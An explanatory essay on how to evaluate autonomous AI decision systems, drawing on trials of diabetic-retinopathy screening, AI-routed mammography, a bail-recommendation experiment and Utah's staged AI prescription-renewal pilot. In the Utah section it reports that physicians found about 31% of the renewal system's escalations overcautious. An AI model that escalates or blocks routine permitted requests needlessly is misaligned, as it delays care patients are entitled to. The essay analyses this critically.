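| Sensitivity (share of people with the disease whom the system flags) | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | below 75% | 85% |
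| Specificity (share of people without it whom the system clears) | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | below 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Patients with usable images | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% | – | – |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its targets. The whole confidence interval for specificity lies above the target, but only the point estimate for sensitivity does, and the true sensitivity could be about 82%, below the target. Their planned statistical test established that sensitivity was above 75%.

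The system missed 25 of the 198 people who had the disease. Most of the people it missed had milder disease than the rest of this group. It flagged everyone in the more advanced grades of retinopathy and 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight. When the researchers applied a second reference standard, which added scans of the thickness of the retina, they counted 51 people with sight-threatening disease, of whom the system had missed 4. The scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people. The human readers had recognised it in only 6 of them, while the system had flagged 16.

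The system could not use the images of 33 patients, 10 of whom had the disease. If an office refers all 33 to a specialist, sensitivity hardly changes, at 88%, while specificity falls from an unadjusted 89.5% to about 86%. If the office does nothing further for them, sensitivity falls to 83%. Another 40 patients had no reference grade. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the system was wrong about all 40, sensitivity was still 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%.

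An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Part of the ten-point drop probably comes from how the laboratory dataset was graded. The expert readers had graded the same limited images that the system saw, so they could not find disease outside them. Inexperienced photographers and unselected patients probably contributed too, and a test on old images would not have shown the effect of either.

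### What one group of patients can't show

The trial had a single arm, so no group received ordinary care for comparison. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. Those studies involved different patients, and without the doctors' specificity it is impossible to tell whether they were missing disease or using a higher threshold for diagnosing it.

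The main benefit of IDx-DR may be that it reaches more patients, rather than its accuracy. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. Among 1,000 patients, 194 would have the eye disease that IDx-DR detects, based on the rate in the trial before the researchers began recruiting higher-risk patients. If half of the 1,000 see a specialist who finds 73% of cases, about 71 people learn that they have the disease. Even a perfect specialist would find only 97. If the office tests everyone with IDx-DR, about 163 people learn that they have it.

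The advantage shrinks if people ignore the referral. If only half of the 163 see a specialist, about 81 get the care they need, fewer than with the perfect specialist and not many more than with the ordinary one. The trial didn't measure whether patients followed up or whether anyone kept their sight.

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a paper on detecting retinal damage, describes a randomised trial called ACCESS, in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed an eye screening to 100%. This is direct evidence that an autonomous system can get more people examined, but not that they lose less vision. The review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* reports that a Dutch study of IDx-DR found a sensitivity of 79% to 91% and a specificity of 85% to 94%, depending on the grading standard. Because sensitivity varied by twelve points within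 one study of one system, a hospital comparing two suppliers' figures should first check that both used the same standard.

IDx-DR's authority is also limited to retinopathy and doesn't extend to eye disease in general. Eleven patients in the American trial had an enlarged optic cup (the hollow in the middle of the optic disc), a possible sign of glaucoma. The system flagged only five of them, though it wasn't required to find glaucoma. An office that replaces a full eye examination with IDx-DR misses whatever else the specialist would have noticed, and a trial that scores only retinopathy doesn't measure what was missed.

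### One radiologist or two

Sweden's breast screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening in which an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. According to Lund University, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the image, and the system also marked suspicious areas for them.

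The AI therefore decided only how many radiologists read each image. It could not clear a woman or recall her for further tests, and at least one radiologist looked at every image. Reports that "AI" beat radiologists in this trial describe the combined result of radiologists and AI.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises the trial's earlier results. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Radiologists had 44.3% less reading to do with AI. The routing alone would produce about this saving, since about 90% of examinations went to one reader and the rest to two, which reduces the average from 2 readings per examination to 1.1.

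The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The trial used this measure because finding more cancers doesn't prove that a process misses fewer dangerous ones. Some of the extra cancers may grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

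| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20% in advance, and the upper limit fell just below the required 1.20. The medical news site ecancer reported that AI-supported screening reduces interval-cancer diagnoses by 12%, but the data don't establish a reduction. The difference was about 11 women out of almost 106,000, and the interval includes an 18% increase.

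The gain in sensitivity, the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found, is statistically significant but also needs careful interpretation. Based on the published rates, screening found roughly 339 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, while about 82 and 93 interval cancers, respectively, turned up later. Most of the gain therefore comes from the 77 extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, so many of the extra cases must be ones that standard screening would have found later or never. Only longer follow-up can show how many of those women benefited.

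The trial is still very strong evidence for a hospital deciding whether to let an AI system choose the number of readers. The process cut the reading by almost half and was shown not to miss many more cancers. But the trial can't separate the effect of the routing from that of the marks on the images, so a hospital that adopts only one of them would be using a process the trial didn't test.

Randomisation matters even in large studies. Germany's PRAIM study, which included 463,094 women, found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 5.7 without it. But *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that the researchers grouped examinations by whether the radiologists had used the AI, rather than assigning women at random. If radiologists used it more on some kinds of examination than others, the groups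 would have differed from the start, and a larger sample wouldn't correct that.

### When AI alone clears an image

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Córdoba, Spain, of a process in which the AI system declared low-risk mammograms normal without any radiologist reading them. Two radiologists, with AI support, read the rest. Each of the 31,301 women's examinations went through both this process and standard double reading, so the researchers could compare the two on the same women.

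| Per 10,000 women | Standard double reading | AI clears low-risk images |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 20,000 | about 7,300 |
| Women recalled for tests | 480 | 550 |
| Cancers detected | 63 | 73 |

The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. With this 14.8% increase, the new process failed its non-inferiority test on recalls. This is a failure under the rule that a trial has to meet the standards it set for itself, and a screening programme that can't handle more recalls should treat it as one.

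It is a mild failure, though, because cancer detection rose by 15.2%, almost exactly as much as recalls, so the number of women recalled for each cancer found stayed at about seven and a half. Whether finding ten more cancers is worth 60 more false alarms depends on how much harm a missed cancer and a false alarm each do, as in the expected-harm comparison for refunds. The extra recalls came from the radiologists and not from the AI's authority to clear images, since a cleared image never leads to a recall. Under the new process, radiologists recalled about 15% of the women whose images they read. They may have been readier to recall because they saw only suspicious images, already marked by the AI. In the group screened with tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles, recalls and detection both stayed about the same.

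ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI system, confirms in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that every examination in this trial also had a standard double reading. This protected the women and let the researchers count cancers that the AI had cleared but the radiologists found. A cancer that both missed would appear only later, and the trial's main outcomes were workload, detection and recalls, not interval cancers. The trial therefore provides much better evidence for AI-only clearing than a replay of old images does, but weaker evidence than MASAI provides for choosing the number of readers.

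*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research published from 2015 to 2025, concludes that nobody has produced the evidence needed to replace radiologists with an autonomous system. The Córdoba trial came after that period and tests only whether a system can safely handle the easiest two-thirds of cases. The review also pooled studies of how well AI ranks images with cancer above images without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.89, but a new programme could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96, and neither the year nor the design of the studies explained the variation. A hospital in another country therefore needs to check the system locally before it relies on either trial.

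### Three processes from one experiment

None of these trials compared all three ways of deciding: people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) worked out how to compare them even when the law requires a person to make every final decision. They applied the method to their own experiment on bail in Dane County, Wisconsin.

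When police arrest someone there, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a promise to return to court. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a fixed formula, uses age and eight or so facts about past and present charges to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case but randomly chose whether to show it to the judge. Their interim data cover 1,891 first arrests.

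| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both favour release | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Judge releases, PSA recommends bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge requires bail, PSA recommends release | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Both favour bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The judge agreed with the PSA somewhat more often after seeing it, but required bail in about a quarter of cases either way. The table doesn't show which decisions were right. Ben-Michael and colleagues count bail as a mistake if the person would not have committed a new crime when released, and release as a mistake if the person does commit one. They can observe only mistaken releases, because nobody knows what the people required to post bail would have done if simply released (the selective labels problem).

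Randomisation offers a way around it. Because chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released should be the same in both groups. That share consists of the people the judge rightly released (true negatives, *TN*) and those the judge needlessly required to post bail (false positives, *FP*), so

$$FP_{\text{with}} + TN_{\text{with}} = FP_{\text{without}} + TN_{\text{without}}$$

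and therefore

$$FP_{\text{with}} - FP_{\text{without}} = TN_{\text{without}} - TN_{\text{with}}$$

The right-hand side contains only people whom the judge released, so the researchers can measure it. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people in each group, a judge without the PSA releases 570 who stay out of trouble and 180 who don't. With the PSA, the corresponding numbers are 575 and 165. Wrongful releases fell by 15, and needless bail must have fallen by 5. The PSA therefore prevented 20 mistakes per 1,000 decisions, though the researchers cannot tell how many mistakes the judge made in total.

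AI alone is harder to evaluate because the PSA never decided a case. When the judge and the PSA agree, replacing the judge would change nothing. When the judge released someone the PSA would have held, the outcome is known. But when the judge required bail and the PSA recommended release, the outcome of release is unknown, so the researchers calculate what would follow if the PSA were right in as many of these cases as possible, and then if it were right in as few as possible.

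Suppose, for example, that in the 943 cases in which the judge didn't see the PSA, 60 of the 195 people released against its recommendation were arrested again. The PSA would have been right about those 60 and wrong about the other 135, which is 75 more mistakes than the judge made about this group. There were also 89 people whom the judge held but the PSA recommended releasing. If the PSA was right about all 89, it would make 14 fewer mistakes than the judge overall. If it was wrong about all of them, it would make 164 more. Its error rate would therefore be between 1.5 percentage points lower than the judge's and 17.4 points higher. The cases in which the judge saw the PSA narrow this range a little, because the judge released more of the people it recommended releasing, so more outcomes are known.

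### What the judges gained, and what the method assumes

In the version of their paper published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the PSA to the judge had no statistically significant effect on either kind of mistake. If the PSA had decided alone, it would have required needless bail substantially more often. When they had Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, decide from the same information the PSA uses, it also required needless bail too often.

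They conclude that AI alone is less accurate than the judge, which is a little stronger than their main result. For new crimes, the data clearly favour the judge only if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to an arrest, and the comparison is inconclusive if the two mistakes are equally bad. But the researchers tried treating needless bail as anywhere from 0.01 to 100 times as bad as the other mistake, and at no point did the data favour the PSA. In the 2024 version, they also report that the PSA would have made significantly more mistakes overall about missed court dates and violent crimes.

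The method assumes that the recommendation affects the arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's decision, so the judge mustn't tell anyone what the PSA recommended. It also assumes that seeing the PSA in one case doesn't change how the judge decides later cases. A judge who had learned what the PSA tends to recommend might apply the same approach in every case, and the two groups would then look alike even if the PSA had a real effect. The researchers restricted the analysis to first arrests partly to reduce this risk, and cite earlier evidence that it was small.

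The definition of a correct decision is a more serious limitation. It depends only on what a person would do if released, not on whether requiring bail would have prevented it. If someone pays bail and then commits a crime, the decision to require bail still counts as correct. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that accounting for the effect of bail would require stronger assumptions.

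The bail result is weak evidence about current AI in general. The PSA is a simple formula, and Llama 3 got no more information than the formula did, while the judge could hear from the people in the courtroom. The trial's design is more widely useful. A shop could calculate a recommendation for every refund request, show it to its clerks for a random half of the requests, and learn whether the clerks do better with it. The shop could then put bounds on how well the system would do alone, before letting it decide any cases.

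Ben-Michael and colleagues also derive a rule that follows the AI only in the kinds of case where it would outperform the judge even under the worst assumption about the missing outcomes. In Dane County, judges using this rule would have followed the PSA only for people with several high risk scores, which would have improved the worst-case error rate by 0.4 percentage points. An institution wary of delegation could reasonably adopt the same rule, though it would often delegate very few decisions.

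### When adding a person makes decisions worse

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever was better alone. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the combinations often fell short on decision-making tasks and showed more promise on creative ones.

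Combining people with AI tended to improve performance when people alone were better than the AI, and to worsen it when the AI alone was better. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where AI alone was right 73% of the time, more often than people working alone or with its help.

A human reviewer can introduce more mistakes than they correct. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 40 of its mistakes but overturns 60 of its 900 correct decisions. Together they make 120 mistakes, 20 more than the system alone. To reduce the total, the reviewer has to correct a share of the mistakes more than nine times as large as the share of correct decisions they overturn, or more than 99 times as large if the system is right 99% of the time. More accurate systems are therefore harder to improve by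 review, unless reviewers are very selective. But if the 40 corrected mistakes included the few that could have killed someone, the reviewer would still be worth having.

The benchmark in this meta-analysis is strict, since a team can fall short of the AI alone and still do better than the people it replaces, which may be all a hospital needs. The average covers many kinds of tasks and ways of dividing the work, and most of the experiments came before current language models. In MASAI, the AI decided where to direct attention and radiologists judged the images. This combination did well, but the trial had no AI-only group, so nobody can tell whether it would have beaten the AI alone.

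### The claim that AI alone will outperform doctors

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the researcher Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs the health company Curai. They argue that AI alone will probably provide better care in cognitive tasks than doctors, with or without AI, and that superior autonomous systems will be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". Epocrates quotes them as concluding that this "is unsettling but seems probable" for five fundamental tasks.

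The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). That is a fair question about what patients want, but it doesn't address the argument that keeping a doctor in charge could make their care worse.

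The argument is that AI alone will be better than doctors at the task, and that a doctor who can overrule it will then lower its performance. Vaccaro and colleagues provide good support for the second claim, though mostly from experiments outside hospitals. They provide no support for the first, because their results show that the outcome depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task.

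Evidence for AI diagnosis is growing, but it comes mainly from tests on written cases. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reports that a language model outperformed doctors on published cases and real emergency-room records, and presents this as a reason to run clinical trials, not a substitute for them. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a paper in *Nature Medicine*, compares recent studies and warns that most rely on simulated cases and don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care. In a written case, someone has already examined the patient and decided which facts to record, which can be the hardest part of the job. Medical Economics reports that in a few studies since 2024, doctors alone matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features.

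The trials support the prediction only for narrow tasks. IDx-DR shows that a system can diagnose one disease well enough to decide on referral without a specialist, and that patients can benefit even if a specialist would have been more accurate. The Córdoba trial makes it plausible that AI can clear many mammograms alone. Neither system treats anyone, and in both cases a doctor takes over every patient the system flags as possibly ill. The bail experiment is evidence against the prediction, but it tested much weaker tools than the ones Emanuel and his co-authors have in mind. Together, these results don't make 2030 an unreasonable guess for "some" workflows, but they give little support to "many".

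A direct test would randomly assign real patients to a doctor, a doctor with AI, or AI alone with a route for escalation, and track their health as well as the accuracy of the diagnoses. Medical Economics reports that rules on liability, regulation and payment currently limit such tests. A hospital could start with the bail design, which doesn't require any patient to depend on AI alone. But that design gives precise answers only where the AI and the doctors mostly agree. If the AI is much better than the doctors, it will often disagree with them, and the bounds will be too wide to prove that it is better.

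## Supervised pilots before independence

A staged pilot gives an AI system live cases and reduces human review step by step. In the first stage, a person approves every decision before it takes effect. In the second, people review every decision afterwards, and in the third they review only a sample. The system gains the authority to decide when the second stage begins, so the evidence from the first stage has to justify that step. Like the IDx-DR trial, a pilot usually has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the old process did better.

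### What each stage can detect

Suppose a shop tests its refund system on 250 requests in the first stage and 1,000 more in the second. A mistake that the system makes in 1% of requests has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in the first stage. One that it makes in 0.1% of requests has only a 22% chance, which rises to 71% by the end of the second stage. These figures assume that clerks recognise every mistake they see. The shop can test this by planting some wrong recommendations in the queue and counting how many the clerks reject.

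The first stage is the safest, but it leaves selective labels, because a blocked payment has no outcome to observe. The second stage shows the consequences of the system's decisions, such as complaints and repeat claims, but some errors do damage before anyone notices them. This stage therefore suits decisions that the shop can reverse, and the clerks have to review them soon enough to do so.

The third stage detects rare errors slowly. If clerks check a random 5% of decisions, the system will make an average of 20 serious errors by the time one lands in the sample. With a 10% sample, the average is 10. These averages are the same for a busier shop, because it accumulates errors faster but also checks more cases. The shop can do better by reviewing every large refund and sampling only the rest.

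### What Utah and Doctronic agreed

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system built by Doctronic, a telehealth company, renews prescriptions. Utah suspended the state rules that would have prevented it, and the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which, despite its title, the parties signed in October 2025.

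The agreement lists 192 drugs, mostly for common long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and excludes controlled substances. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not prescribe a new drug or change a dose. A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It either renews the prescription or refers the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

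| Phase | Cases in the signed agreement | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts disagree about whether the 250 refers to patients or prescriptions. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) gives it as patients, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives it as prescriptions in each class of drug. The signed agreement specifies patients, but the state has since changed the rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medications now moves to phase 2 separately, once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has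 approved the move.

The change makes the test much stronger for the riskier drugs. The original list divides 192 drugs into nine classes, and the class that prevents blood clots has only five drugs. If patients had requested every drug equally often, about six or seven of the first 250 requests would have been for these drugs, and the system could then have begun renewing them without prior approval. If the groups match the classes, the system now needs 250 prescriptions for clot-preventing drugs alone, and about 2,250 in total.

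Counting prescriptions instead of patients weakens the test a little because one patient may renew several drugs. If each patient renewed two drugs and the two results had a correlation of 0.5, 250 prescriptions would provide about as much evidence as 167 independent cases.

Every month Doctronic has to report how many requests the system accepted and refused, how many of each were reviewed by physicians, how often the physicians agreed with the system, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm it learns that a renewal caused. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

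The agreement sets no numerical condition for moving from one phase to the next. It lists "benchmarks" for phase 1, including how often physicians agree with the system and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy successfully, but gives no required value for any of them. Under the agreement, the state could promote a system with 80% agreement or decline to promote one with 99%.

### The first results

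In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of these escalations overcautious.

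For every 1,000 requests, these percentages come to:

| Physician's view | System recommended renewal | System escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to renew | 655 | 87 |
| Needs more information | 65 | 193 |

The bottom row matters most for a decision about independence. Physicians thought 258 requests needed more information. The system escalated 193 of them, or about 75%, and would have renewed the rest. The 91% agreement rate doesn't show this because most requests are easy, and a system that renewed every request would have agreed with physicians about 74% of the time.

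The state also published a more favourable figure of 97%, the share of recommendations that at least one physician considered appropriate. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second physician reviewed the case when the first asked for more information. So the second physician sided with the system in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. By this looser standard, the system would have wrongly renewed 22 of the 1,000 requests.

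This way of counting can only raise the agreement rate, because the second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned. If a second physician had also reviewed the approved 91% and questioned 9% of those, both physicians would have agreed with the system on only about 83% of its recommendations. If each physician has an independent 80% chance of noticing that a renewal is unsafe, a single physician would approve it 20% of the time, while at least one of two would approve it 36% of the time.

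The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information its system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a symptom, or a patient forgot to mention a drug, both physicians could approve the same unsafe renewal. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than a review by outside physicians with the patient's full medical record.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, so any confidence bound has to be based on an assumed number.

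| Renewals the system recommended (assumed) | First physician objected (9%): 95% upper bound | Neither physician approved (3%): 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| 200 | 13.1% | 5.8% |
| 500 | 11.4% | 4.6% |

Even with results from 500 recommendations, the long-run share of renewals that neither physician would approve could be almost one in 20. The results would also provide little evidence about serious harm, since a physician who asks for a blood test hasn't necessarily found a dangerous prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic itself classified the disagreements it had reported by then as ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

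Before the pilot, Doctronic had reported a much higher figure. In a study whose authors included both company founders, the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Utah officials said this analysis helped inform their decision to proceed. But the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the visits, so in at least 91 of them the plans counted as aligned although the diagnoses differed. The same treatment may have suited both diagnoses, or the study may have defined alignment loosely.

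Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether a long-standing prescription is still safe. On prescription safety, physicians agreed 91% of the time, and the gap between that and 99.2% is too large to be chance, even if they reviewed only 100 recommendations. The study was a reason to run a supervised pilot, but it didn't justify skipping phase 1.

### When to move on, and when to go back

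Utah has set numerical conditions for other pilots. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's comparison of the two pilot agreements. Doctronic's system would not meet the first condition whether its figure is 91% or 97%.

Legion's first condition allows at most four disagreements in 250. A system that physicians would agree with 99% of the time in the long run has an 89% chance of passing, while one at 97% has a 13% chance, so the condition separates the two reasonably well. But it may require more agreement than physicians reach among themselves. The State of Utah claims in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, that reviewers agree with Doctronic's system as often as they agree with each other.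 If that is about 91% of the time, a competent physician in the system's place would also fail Legion's test. A very high threshold can also pressure a company's own reviewers to approve doubtful cases.

It would be better to have outside physicians judge the disputed cases and to set separate limits for minor and serious errors. The state's conditions for Nolla Health, whose system prescribes acne creams, come closer to this. The *Frequently Asked Questions* require two independent physicians to approve each prescription at first. Before Nolla can switch to review after prescriptions are issued, physicians must agree with the system at least 95% of the time, and the system must not miss any "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out automatic treatment.

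A perfect record on hard stops, the conditions that should stop the system, is stronger evidence when more patients have them. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) puts Nolla's first stage at 100 patients. If five of them have a hard stop and the system catches all five, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still 45%. To bring that below 5%, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. The company could add simulated patients with these conditions to reach that number, since waiting for enough real ones might take years.

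An institution also has to decide in advance what would pause a pilot or send it back a stage. For pilots like Nolla's, any severe harm to a patient, critical system failure or data breach stops the system from acting alone, and physicians go back to approving every case. The company has to report the event to regulators within 24 hours. Doctronic's signed agreement has no such automatic rule. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the state can demand a corrective plan and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate, but someone first has to notice the failure and decide to act.

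Some warning signs appear before anyone is hurt. Suppose a system normally escalates 28% of requests, and one week it escalates only 15 out of 100. A drop that large would rarely happen by chance. The company may have changed the software, or patients may have learned which answers lead to a renewal. Either possibility justifies returning to full approval until someone finds the cause. The pilot should also return to full approval whenever the model version changes.

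### The medical board's objections and the state's replies

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only afterwards. They also argued that a physician must reassess the patient before a renewal, because doses may need adjusting and new side effects or interactions may have appeared.

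The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It said that physicians were still approving every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, and that the system does a full assessment and escalates complex cases. It promised phase 2 would begin only after "consistent safety" in phase 1, and invited the board to examine the data.

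The first of these replies is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it doesn't address the board's main worry about what happens when physicians stop approving each case. The American College of Physicians also opposes letting an AI system approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. It argued that renewals are often more complex than they look, and that a request for one can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

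Whether that chance matters depends partly on how prescriptions are renewed now. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew them without any contact with the patient. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy similarly compared the system's lack of access to patients' medical records with the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. This is the right comparison, but the pilot doesn't measure it. Researchers would have to put the same requests through ordinary practice and count how many worsening patients were noticed each way. The state's slides list improved medical record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

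Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, raised two other problems in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). TechTarget summarises them as unclear accountability when a wrong renewal injures a patient, and "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted system with less scrutiny than the system first received. Utah has since listed Mello among its advisers.

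On accountability, the state's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, that companies must insure themselves or hold malpractice cover, and that patients keep their right to sue. But the signed agreement protects that physician from professional discipline for merely being the named prescriber, as long as they relied on the system and didn't deal with the patient directly. A physician's name on the prescription therefore doesn't mean that the physician made the decision or that the licensing authority would discipline them for it. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) quotes Mello as saying that the courts haven't yet settled whether the company behind the AI is responsible.

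The state has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, flecainide (for irregular heartbeat) and butalbital (an ingredient in a headache medicine). It also set up a working group with the board and commissioned an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data. The slides list the evaluation as "initiated" and give no results. HealthDay reports that Nolla met the board before the state approved its pilot, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

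In October 2026 a physician still had to approve every one of Doctronic's prescription renewals, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* advertises the "authority to renew prescriptions without a physician in the loop". The agreement provides for that authority, but not during phase 1. The pilot's first term was due to end the same month, and the state would decide separately whether to continue it. HealthDay wrote in early November that the state had kept the programme, but mentioned neither an extension nor a move to phase 2.

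### What a pilot can miss

Suppose one renewal in 2,000 causes serious harm. If the pilot's first 1,250 patients each renew one prescription, there is a 54% chance that none of them is seriously harmed. The state might then expand the programme, and 100,000 renewals would seriously harm about 50 people. By the zero-failure bound, ruling out a rate of one in 2,000 would take about 6,000 renewals with no serious harm. Physicians or hospitals would also have to trace every harm back to the renewal.

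That tracing is hard when the harm comes late. A patient who renews a drug for 90 days without an overdue blood test may feel well, then develop kidney trouble months later and see a doctor who has never heard of Doctronic. The agreement requires the company to report only harms it becomes aware of. To find the rest, the state could compare hospital admissions among patients who used the system with those among similar patients who renewed the same drugs elsewhere. It would have to follow both groups for longer than the pilot's 12 months.

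Ordinary patients also rarely try to deceive the system, so 250 of them provide almost no evidence about the few who will. An outside team that tried to break Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The state replied on its status page that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. Those limits are reassuring about drugs with a street value, but they don't show what happens when a patient hides a side effect to get a renewal, which takes no technical skill. Repeated attacks by outside testers would give better evidence about this kind of deception than more months of normal use.

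People may also behave differently once review ends. Patients who have been escalated may learn to give answers that avoid it, and Fierce Healthcare reports that many already return for second and third prescriptions. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told the same outlet that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications now that physicians have found it overcautious. That would move some of the 87 unnecessary escalations in the table above to the renewal column, but probably also some of the 193 necessary ones, and the phase 1 results can't show how many.

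The state could detect such changes in phases 2 and 3 by still sending a small random share of renewals to a physician for approval, without telling patients which ones. If physicians questioned 9% of 200 recommendations in phase 1 and 18% of 200 a year later, the increase would probably not be due to chance. Reviewing renewals only after they take effect makes this comparison harder, because a physician may be more reluctant to object to a prescription the patient is already taking.

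## Safety records of systems already in use

The record of a system in wide use can sometimes show how often it causes rare, serious harm, which a pilot with a few thousand cases can't. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet and runs driverless taxis in five American areas, has one of the most detailed records. Remote staff can answer queries from the software about a confusing scene, but nobody approves the car's manoeuvres in advance.

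### 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, according to the company's published safety data. Waymo compares their number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers |
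|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 58 |
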